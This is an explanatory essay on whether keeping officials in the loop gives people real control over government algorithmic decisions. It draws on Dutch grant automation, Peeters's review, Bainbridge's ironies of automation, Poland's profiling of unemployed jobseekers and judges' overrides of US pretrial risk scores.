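# Does keeping a human in the loop preserve human control over government algorithmic decisions?

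## The argument that a human in the loop may not be in control

Public agencies use algorithms to calculate benefits, choose tax returns for audit, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. An algorithm here is a procedure that a computer follows to turn data about a person into a decision, score or recommendation. Some apply a statute step by step, while others use statistical patterns in past cases. Critics object that outsiders cannot inspect many of the systems, that the data reflect old biases, and that a standard procedure handles people in unusual circumstances badly. Governments usually answer that an official has the final say.

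A human is in the loop when an official must act before an algorithm's output takes effect on a person. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Policies that promise human oversight are common, and the researcher Ben Green has surveyed them. Some laws require "meaningful human involvement", which means real review rather than token approval, though the exact requirements differ from one law to the next.

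An official at an employment office might see on her screen a jobseeker's record, a score estimating his chance of finding work within three months, a recommendation against paying for a training course, and a button marked "accept". *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of roughly this kind. The prediction uses features such as age, gender and care duties, and the person who makes the final decision knows the labour market but is not an expert in the algorithm.

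She can press the button, and she may also be able to override the recommendation by choosing a different answer. How much discretion she has depends on the law and on the office. A statute may allow her to depart from the recommendation while the software has no field for doing so, or the field may exist but her manager wants a written reason every time she uses it. If she does nothing more, the case still gets an outcome, which is the default. Designers and managers made the system-level decisions before she logged in. They chose the features, the three-month horizon, the score below which the office refuses a course, and the number of courses on offer, and those choices apply to every case she sees.

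### The button in the Dutch student-grant office

This argument is not new. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced the Dutch student grant office's move from paper files to the web. The office began as a street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose employees deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what each one gets. Grant officials telephoned students to ask how they were doing and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

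Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so each addition left less room for judgement. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A new statute in 1986 removed that step, so staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data, and the remaining employees build the software, manage production or deal with questions and complaints.

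Discretion moved to the people who decide how a program will define a vague statutory term. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers and legal staff as the successors of the old grant officials. Their example is the rule on students' travel expenses, which the designers translated into software in a way that the administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone's cases at once, rather than just one clerk's, and the clerks who use the software cannot correct it.

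By the 2010s the large Dutch agencies had gone much further in automating decisions. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. Officials handle the rest. In child benefits, these are cases that the system has flagged as a possible fraud risk, or cases with an international element for which the database holds too little information. In tax, fraud-risk rules select the cases. The software therefore determines which people get a human reviewer, and some of them are already under suspicion when the review begins.

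Still, digitisation does not always eliminate officials' discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite research on inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their freedom of action after their agencies digitised enforcement. They also cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that discretion in such organisations survives in concealed form. Officials who cannot change a system's output can sometimes change the data they enter, so a log with no overrides is weak evidence that nobody exercised judgement.

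### Peeters's review of the evidence

In *The agency of algorithms* (2020), Rik Peeters turned concerns like these into a general argument about human review. Peeters works on public administration at CIDE, a research centre in Mexico City, according to the announcement of the journal issue containing his article, *Experts advocate responsible and transparent use of algorithms in government* (2020). He says that people who ask for transparency assume officials who can inspect an algorithm will find its errors, and that people who ask for discretion assume officials who can overrule it will do so when the result is bad. He accepts that designers can build in both options, but denies that officials will automatically use them. He calls the assumption that they will "still largely untested".

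Reason's *Welcoming Our New Algorithmic Overlords?* (2016) had already reported a version of this worry from the philosopher John Danaher, that people may remain in the loop, able to reject or modify a determination before it takes effect, yet be reluctant to do so. Peeters added a literature review. In March 2020 he searched two social science databases, followed citations in both directions and found 63 publications in English or Dutch on algorithms in the public sector. He sorted their findings into three design features that determine what an official can do and four human factors that influence how the official acts.

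He uses the "agency" of algorithms to mean that people act differently around them, as drivers slow down for a speed bump, and that this effect goes beyond what the code calculates. He does not mean that algorithms want anything.

The first design feature is the level of automation. Peeters describes it using the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which he borrows from an analysis of military drones and applies to a tax office, citing Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*. His usage differs from the common one, which Tschiatschek and colleagues summarise. In the common usage, "in the loop" means that the process requires human interaction, and "on the loop" means that a human monitors or supervises it.

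| Position of the human | Common use | Peeters's tax office |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An official must act before the output takes effect | The algorithm selects whom to audit; officials decide what to do next |
| On the loop | The system acts; a person watches and can step in | The algorithm selects targets and suggests an enforcement step; officials decide whether to follow it |
| Out of the loop | The system acts without a person | The algorithm selects targets and enforces by itself |

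The employment official with her "accept" button is "in the loop" under the common definition but "on the loop" under Peeters's. The common definitions are better to keep because they depend on whether anything happens to a citizen before an official acts. But Peeters's scheme makes a distinction they miss, between an official who receives a name and must work out her own response and one who receives a name with the response filled in. He treats the whole range as a continuum and notes that people are rarely out of the loop altogether, because somebody at least wrote the objective and somebody usually has to carry out the result.

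Whether the algorithm applies rules or makes predictions matters just as much. A rule-based system determines, for example, whether a family qualifies for a benefit, and the people who run it can in principle trace each step back to a statute. A predictive system estimates a risk, such as fraud or reoffending, from patterns across many people. Peeters finds that the two tend to create opposite problems for officials. The reasoning in a rule-based system can be followed, but the clerk using it sees little of that reasoning and has little room to depart from it. A judge or social worker using a predictive system usually has wide formal discretion to disagree but has poor means of telling when she should, because the prediction may rest on patterns in more data than anyone can read.

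The number of organisations sharing the data also matters. Peeters distinguishes chains from networks. In a chain, such as police passing files to a prosecutor, agencies work in a fixed sequence, usually under one legal framework and with agreed definitions. In a network, they draw on each other's records without a fixed sequence, common definitions or a way to send corrections back. An official in a network may have full authority over her own decision but none over the income figure or address it depends on. In earlier work, Peeters and Arjan Widlak found that Dutch agencies using civil registry data tended to rely on it completely, and that errors spread from one agency to the next because nobody compared the record with the citizen's actual situation.

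### Why officials leave their discretion unused

Suppose the design is generous and the official can see the reasons and change the result. Peeters's human factors concern what happens then.

People decide with limited information, time and mental capacity, which Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Under these limits, an official may misread an algorithm's output. Peeters cites three accounts of this. Hannah-Moffat observed well-trained practitioners treating a correlation in a risk score as a cause. Werth found that parole officers in California tended to see a "high-risk" offender as an inherently dangerous person. Monahan and Skeem describe judges confusing risk with blame. An official who makes these mistakes can see the score and has the power to disregard it, but she misunderstands what it means.

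Satisficing, another of Simon's terms, means settling for an acceptable answer because a better one takes effort or carries risk. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it can mean reading the whole file and defending the choice if things go wrong. Peeters quotes the claim, from a 2018 French parliamentary report, that a judge finds it far easier to follow an algorithm than to study a prisoner's record. The claim is plausible, but it isn't based on any measurement. His evidence from the Dutch registry is better, because the researchers looked at how agencies worked and found that nobody had an incentive to check.

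The third factor is automation bias, in which officials trust a machine's output more than it deserves and check other evidence less. Howard and colleagues, whom Peeters cites, found that people matched faces less accurately with an algorithm's help because they took its answer as their starting point. Automation bias and satisficing look identical in a log, since both appear as accepted recommendations, but they need different remedies. An official who suspects that the score is wrong but has forty files to close needs time and a manager who will back her, while one who believes the score needs to see some of its mistakes. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) describe a further pattern, selective adherence, in which officials follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or something they already believe.

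Professionalism can also lead frontline workers to resist algorithms. Hannah-Moffat and colleagues observed Canadian correctional workers using predictive tools on their own terms and sometimes overruling them in favour of their own expertise. Keddell found that child-protection workers in New Zealand had reservations about predictions that they could not explain to families but would have to answer for. Elish calls this predicament the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, because the person nearest the decision takes the blame for a procedure she barely controls. Peeters infers that much depends on whether an organisation lets its staff act for the citizen in front of them. Professional confidence does not guarantee good judgement, however, since the grant officials who docked money from girls who could sew were also confident.

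Peeters does not claim that his review is exhaustive, and he says there was little empirical work on public administration in 2020. Much of his evidence on individual behaviour comes from criminal justice and policing, and many of the studies show that a pattern occurs but not how often. This evidence is enough to refute the assumption that officials will use whatever oversight designers build in, but not to estimate how often they fail to use it.

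### What reliable automation leaves for people to do

The mechanism behind much of this predates government algorithms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where an automatic system runs the process or the aircraft and an operator watches and takes over when it fails. Its central irony is that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate, the most important of which is checking the automatic system.

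People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge reports that, in studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers who tried to force attention by making operators keep a log found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a typed justification for each accepted score may fail in the same way. If a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, even an attentive person cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. And if the agency installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because it is unclear on what basis she should prefer her own answer to the computer's.

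People who monitor an automated system can also lose the skill to take over from it. They find knowledge harder to retrieve when they don't use it, and they can build it only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge was concerned that the monitors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would not have the chance to learn. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

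Later researchers sorted her observations into four control problems, which Peeters applies to the public sector. They are capacity (the machine processes more than supervisors can), attention (supervisors cannot stay alert to rare faults), attitude (they come to assume that the system is right) and currency (their skills decay). He classes the first two as bounded rationality and the third as automation bias. Satisficing has no clear counterpart on the list, because a control-room operator who misses an alarm has usually not decided that responding would be inconvenient.

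The analogy between a benefits official and a plant operator has limits. The official may be better placed to stay attentive, because she has to act on cases one at a time rather than monitor a dial, and she can often spend ten minutes on a file without risking an accident. But she is probably worse off for feedback. An operator who makes a wrong adjustment sees the process react, whereas an official who refuses a man a training course seldom learns how he would have done on it. If judgement improves only through feedback, she has little opportunity to improve hers.

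Peeters's own remedy is to train officials in the algorithms they supervise. They surely need some training, because nobody can question a score without knowing what kind of score it is. But Bainbridge warned that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably understand little of it and remember less. Later research on automation has found that experts are roughly as prone to complacency as novices. Training also does not give officials more time for each case when they have forty files waiting.

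### A condition on control

Peeters argues that one can tell very little about who controls a decision from the promise of a human in the loop, unless one also knows how the algorithm affects the official's judgement and what its design lets her see and change. His fourth factor concerns officials who pushed back, and he ends by asking how designers might make oversight meaningful, so he does not dismiss review as useless.

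Officials may defer to an algorithm without always doing so, and rare disagreement does not prove that oversight has failed. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a competent reviewer will accept nearly all of its recommendations, so her acceptance rate will look much like that of a reviewer who has stopped reading them.

Peeters hardly discusses the opposite problem, that an official may have real power and use it badly. Tschiatschek and colleagues model a policymaker who chooses an algorithm to serve some public goal and an official who may alter only a limited share of its recommendations. On a standard machine-learning dataset, they show that even this constrained official can change the results significantly. Such changes may correct the algorithm's errors or add new ones. They also prove that in some settings, a policymaker who ignores what officials will do picks the wrong algorithm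 for her own purposes.

### Counting the errors

The override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the algorithm's output, cannot show whether officials are in control. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and each case has two possible answers, such as a course or no course. Two officials review the same 1,000 cases, and each overrides 50.

| | First official | Second official |
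|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that fix an error | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides that create an error | 10 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 70 | 130 |

Both officials have an override rate of 5%. If the algorithm makes *E* errors and an official fixes *f* of them and creates *c* new ones, then *E* − *f* + *c* remain, so she reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct. Even the first official, who does well, leaves 60 of the original errors uncorrected and adds 10 of her own.

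The second official has some ability to tell good outputs from bad, since she finds twice as many errors as she would by overriding at random, but she still makes the overall result worse. Fifty random overrides would correct about 5 errors, because the algorithm is wrong in one case in ten, and would spoil about 45 good decisions, leaving 140 errors. To break even, half her overrides must land on errors, which is five times the rate expected by chance. If the algorithm erred in only 2% of cases, she would need to beat chance by a factor of 25. The more accurate the system, the better a reviewer must be at spotting its errors for her overrides to help, which is a numerical counterpart to Bainbridge's irony.

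The sum gives all errors equal weight, but administrations have reasons not to. Wrongly stopping a family's benefit may do far more harm than wrongly paying it for another month, so an official who makes ten wrongful payments to prevent five wrongful stops could be doing her job well. The total also doesn't show who gets the corrections. If there is selective adherence, the first official's 40 fixes might go mostly to people she finds sympathetic, and the total would still be 70.

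### Five questions for any system

An agency's claim that a human makes the final decision leaves all of this open. To find out what the official controlled, and whether her control did any good, one has to ask:

1. What was settled before she saw the case? This covers the data, the cut-offs and the default, and also the choice of which people come before a human at all.
2. What did the screen show her? A bare score, a score with reasons and a complete file permit very different kinds of checking.
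3. What did disagreeing cost her? The price may be an extra hour, a written justification, a supervisor's signature or the blame if the case goes wrong.
4. How often did she disagree? The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, though it misses any official who gets her way by adjusting what she types in.
5. Did her disagreeing help? Answering this takes some independent evidence of what the right decision was, which a record of accepted and rejected recommendations does not contain.

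## Profiling the unemployed in Poland: clerks who almost never disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Poland ran a system much like the imaginary employment office described earlier. Clerks in local employment offices interviewed unemployed people, and software scored their answers and used the score to place each person in one of three groups, called profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. Officially the tool was only advisory, because the clerk could change the profile.

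In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a training course, a subsidised job or similar support, yet about 90% belonged to a group that the law treated as a priority. Clerks chose who got help, and different offices chose differently. The labour ministry could not simply give the offices orders, because they had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could supply their software. The research group AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* points out that the ministry wanted clerks to have the final say and also to decide more uniformly.

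### From 24 answers to a profile

The score depended on 24 questions. The software answered eight from the registration record, which included age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. The clerk asked the other sixteen. These sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to record each reply by choosing from a fixed list of answers, which the ministry advised clerks not to show jobseekers. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points supposedly meant the person was harder to employ.

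The ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, took it to court and won. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska went through the scoring rules answer by answer. Anyone with more than 22 points went into profile II, and anyone with more than 59 into profile III.

A hypothetical jobseeker is a 52-year-old woman who lives in a remote village, looks after her mother and has been out of work for over two years.

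| Question | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 1 |
| Age | 50 or over | 5 |
| Education | Lower-secondary or below | 8 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Place of residence | Village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 |
| Would she register if she were already insured? | No | 4 |
| Does she expect to find work on her own? | No, the office should find it | 7 |
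| Has she prepared a job application in the last month? | No | 4 |
| Reason to work, apart from income | Securing a pension | 2 |
| Minimum wage or no work? | No work | 7 |
| **Total so far** | | **53** |

This simplified sum assumes that her other answers add nothing and omits the coefficients that the real formula applied to two groups of answers. Even so, the first five rows bring her score above 22 before the clerk has asked what she wants.

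The clerk then asks when she could start work, and she replies that she could once somebody can sit with her mother. The clerk's options include "immediately", which scores 0 and keeps the woman in profile II, and "I'm not able to tell", which scores 8, bringing her total to 61 and moving her into profile III.

In profile II she could apply for training, apprenticeships, subsidised employment or money to start a business, although the office might not have the funds. Profile III excluded her from all the regular programmes, leaving only outsourced services and two optional schemes that offices rarely ran. People in profile I, supposedly the most employable, got mainly job placement. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the shares as 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

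The one advantage of Profile III was that people in it kept their free public health insurance without having to look for work or risk sanctions. Since this woman registered to get the insurance, it isn't obvious which box a sympathetic clerk should tick.

### Fewer than one override in a hundred

AlgorithmWatch reports that, in early statistics, clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a lower figure from a letter the ministry sent to office directors in 2015, which said clerks had changed 0.58% of all profiles. That figure covers only the start of the system, since the two sociologists later trace it to a ministry report on profiling in 2014. A later figure from their research is still very low, with corrections below 4%.

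According to the same letter, 49.3% of the clerks had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each profiling clerk. If a clerk profiled each of them once, the 0.58% rate of changes comes to between one and two per clerk. About half the clerks had therefore used the option to change a profile, but they used it very rarely.

A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification. She also saw a notice, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks accepted the results mainly because they lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

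Most interviews were too short for clerks to learn much that they could use to contradict the score. Ministry records for December 2014 show an average interview of 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most about 15 seconds for each question the clerk was supposed to ask. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that clerks skipped some questions. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where a jobseeker might hesitate to mention an illness or a criminal record.

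Automation bias explains these figures poorly, because the clerks did not especially trust the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They found that the reluctance depended on context, including government policy and how each office was run. Sztandar-Sztanderska has since added professional and technological factors, and in *How Context Matters* (2025) objects that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits. On this evidence, Peeters's satisficing fits the Polish offices better than automation bias does. The clerks already believed the score might be wrong, so warning them of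 this would have told them nothing new.

Some clerks also had reasons to like the profiling results. One told the researchers that she did not have to "take care of" people in profile III, which left her more time for those she could help. Offices with better employment results received extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, which gave them an incentive to focus on promising candidates. Staff often assumed that people in profile III had registered only for the insurance and did not want a job. A clerk who shared this assumption could accept a profile III result because she agreed with it or because it suited her.

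Clerks could also use the override against the jobseeker. The ministry's handbook advised them that they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. In the same training materials, the ministry presented the unemployed as people who might lie to get services. Clerks may therefore have made some of the few recorded overrides out of suspicion, and the 0.58% figure does not measure how many overrides made a jobseeker better off.

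### Changing the answers instead of the result

Clerks could also influence a profile by choosing what they typed in. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. Clerks told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless jobseekers. One picked the nearest option, ticking "too much competition" if employers wanted an address, or "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to keep asking until the person mentioned a difficulty on the list, such as poor health. In some cases the clerk made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

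More ordinary cases also required judgement. Jobseekers often said they would move abroad or commute for three hours a day if the pay were good enough, but the form could not record that condition. Clerks also reworded questions that jobseekers did not understand. If clerks thought they already knew an answer, they filled it in themselves. Jobseekers could not see which answer the clerk had ticked.

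Niklas reports that offices used the tool in very different ways. Many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker hoped for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska likewise found clerks working around the system without openly correcting it.

The low override rate therefore does not prove that Polish clerks were rubber-stamping. Nobody has measured how much disagreement it misses, because research interviews with clerks show that they used workarounds but not how often. The length of the clerks' interviews with unemployed people is better evidence of rubber-stamping. Given that length, the typed justification and the clerks' own accounts, most clerks probably barely reviewed the finished profile, though they still had real influence over it through the answers they selected.

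That influence was a poor substitute for review. A clerk who overrode a result had to give a reason, which others could read and question, but a clerk who picked a different answer left no reason. The jobseeker could not correct the answer or appeal against the profile. Jobseekers could benefit from a generous clerk or be harmed by one who found them dirty or lazy. It is also impossible to tell whether the clerks' interventions, open or hidden, improved decisions overall, because the published figures do not compare the changed profiles with any independent judgement of what each person needed.

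### What the ministry decided before the interview

The score the clerks reviewed had little to do with the test in the statute. Parliament had required offices to assign profiles so that help would be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors for offices to consider, such as readiness to adapt to the labour market, but set no weights for them. A court later confirmed that offices were meant to weigh the factors case by case.

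The ministry's formula fixed the weights for everyone, and internal documents show how the ministry chose them. It wanted about 60% of the unemployed in profile II and 20% in each of the others. A statistician tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until the shares were close to those targets. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that nobody had done a statistical analysis of what the unemployed needed, or estimated their chances of finding work. The score was thus a way of dividing people into groups of roughly the size the ministry wanted, not a forecast that could turn out right or wrong. The eventual shares were far from the plan, with only 2% in profile I.

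In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% and adjusted the formula to match. It had estimated that such changes would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people. Neither parliament nor the public heard about the change. A clerk could move one person from profile III to profile II if she wrote a justification, but she had no say over the recalibration.

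The ministry's list of answers also contained moral and legal judgements. When asked what they could do to improve their chances, jobseekers could say that they would work without a contract. The ministry's handbook treated this as a sign of a good attitude, even though the Labour Code requires a written contract. Other answers rewarded people for accepting more than the statute demanded, such as a commute of over an hour and a half each way. People who said they wanted unemployment benefit or health insurance, both of which the law provided for, received extra points.

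The ministry designed the scoring before it published the draft regulation, so these departures cannot have crept in when programmers translated the law into code, as happened with the Dutch rule on students' travel expenses. It had a first version of the scoring in January 2013 and a final questionnaire that December, but it published the draft regulation only on 30 December, and parliament passed the statute in March 2014. Ministry officials and staff from eight employment offices wrote the questions and agreed the initial points through discussion, and the statistician joined later. Some members of the team saw the algorithm as a way around a law that obliged offices to help people who, in their view, did not want work. Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to pass from clerks to system designers, who in Poland were largely the ministry, with help from some frontline staff.

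### The tribunal's ruling and the end of profiling

Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the employment service and concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring gave women a point that men did not get, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the auditors found that excluding people in profile III from most programmes violated the right to equal treatment.

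The Human Rights Commissioner had meanwhile challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018 on a narrower ground. The constitution requires a statute to specify what personal data the state may collect for such a purpose, but the minister had done so in a regulation. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks exercised real judgement or whether the scoring was fair. Parliament could have met the objection by moving the list of data into the statute, without changing the points, the cut-offs or the green warning. The government abolished profiling instead, and the offices stopped using it in 2019.

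## Risk scores in American courts: judges who disagreed often

American judges who receive risk scores have far more freedom than the Polish clerks had, and they use it. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. When it recommended keeping a defendant in jail, they released the person more than half the time. These judges were exercising their own judgement, but it is harder to tell whether that improved the decisions.

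Most of the research concerns the period between arrest and trial. At a short first hearing, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait at home or in jail, and may require a deposit of money, known as bail, for release. No court has yet convicted the defendant, so the judge is mainly predicting whether he will come back to court and stay out of trouble before trial. Researchers count a missed court date or a new arrest as "pretrial misconduct", although an arrest does not prove that anyone committed a crime.

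### From a criminal record to a recommendation

To build a pretrial score, developers look at past defendants whom judges released, identify which facts about them were associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and assign points to each of those facts. The mid-Atlantic city's tool uses facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and whether the person is already on probation. Totals range from 0 to 73 for missing court and from 0 to 30 for a new arrest, and the software converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. Judges see only the 1-to-6 scores, although they were trained in the points system and could calculate the totals themselves.

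Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before a score can become a recommendation. In this city, a new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain, regardless of the other score. About 16% of defendants get that recommendation. Lower scores lead to a recommendation to release, with or without regular check-ins.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose development the foundation Arnold Ventures funded, separates scoring from recommending. It calculates scores from nine factors covering age and criminal history, and omits race and gender. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), this formula also reflects state law, local policies and values, and available resources. A defendant could therefore receive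 opposite recommendations in two counties even if his scores were the same.

Angelova and colleagues reproduce the report that a judge in the city they studied received about one defendant. The risk scores were 4 for a new arrest and 5 for missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. The report also described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer had added that the defendant might threaten a victim, a witness or the community, showed signs of mental illness and was already awaiting trial on similar charges. The officer recommended overriding the algorithm, which officers do in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

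Judges in this city generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The judges therefore had more information than the score alone, but the hearing added little to what was already on paper.

### A court that relied on the judge's discretion

Judges also use risk scores at sentencing, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether this was allowed. A trial judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. The company treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without seeing how it was calculated, that the score relied on data about groups rather than on him, and that it took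 his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It accepted that such a score describes how groups of similar offenders behave, and held that a judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge could still consider the score alongside other factors, because she remained free to disagree with it. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

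The court thus treated the judge's discretion as a safeguard against a faulty score. But a judge who reads the warnings learns only that scores can be wrong, and she cannot check the one in front of her because the method is secret. The best evidence on whether judges can tell good scores from bad ones anyway comes from bail hearings.

### Kentucky's recommendation and the judges' old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges significantly changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but pretrial release rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes then wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits.

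Judges in Virginia also departed from risk scores at sentencing, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they made exceptions for young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The exceptions were not necessarily mistakes. A judge may think that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but deserves a lighter punishment because of his age, and a risk score estimates only the likelihood of reoffending.

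Kentucky's law also makes it possible to separate the effect of a risk score from that of a recommendation. Before June 2011, the state's judges saw scores without recommendations, according to *Algorithmic Help*, from the economics newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). Afterwards they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, used this change and found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

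The judges already had the score, so the recommendation added little to what they knew about the defendant. Albright's results are consistent with a different effect, in which a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions, including blame. A judge may have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but she can point to an official recommendation if she followed one. Polish clerks likewise found it safer to go along with the software. In Kentucky this pressure favoured release, which many people would welcome, but it would have pushed judges just as strongly to follow a bad recommendation.

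Judges still overrode the recommendations. Lee and colleagues report Albright's finding that judges imposed harsher bail conditions than recommended more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants, which widened racial disparities in detention. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional differences in trends. The two results are not easy to reconcile. One possible explanation is that judges had treated comparable defendants just as unequally before the law, so the unequal overrides would have continued an existing gap rather than created a new one.

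### Comparing a judge with the score

Angelova and colleagues tried to find out whether judges were right to disagree with the algorithm, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they released 83% of defendants, almost the same share as the algorithm recommended, but differed from it on whom to release.

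A judge might override recommendations only because she is more lenient than the designers, even if she agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier. To remove the effect of leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does, starting with the lowest scores. If she releases 80 out of 100 people, the algorithm also releases 80. Whichever releases the group with the lower rate of misconduct is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

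The judge kept some of the algorithm's 80 in jail, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

The court's rota makes it possible to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges cover the court in shifts, day and night, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people who arrive at the same time. Each judge therefore sees much the same mix of defendants, but some release many more of them than others. Suppose one judge released everybody with a score below a certain level. The misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate for everyone below that level, including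 the people her colleagues had jailed.

When no judge releases everyone, Angelova and colleagues estimate the misconduct rate that a judge who did so would have seen. They plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fit a straight line through the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. They repeat this for a series of cut-offs. The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

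By these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Misconduct among the people whom judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The result was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They report the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

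They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection would have. This figure is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. It also implies, oddly, that the people the judges jailed were safer on average than those they released, since the misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants. That is possible, but the gap between the two rates is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, and it depends on where a fitted line ends.

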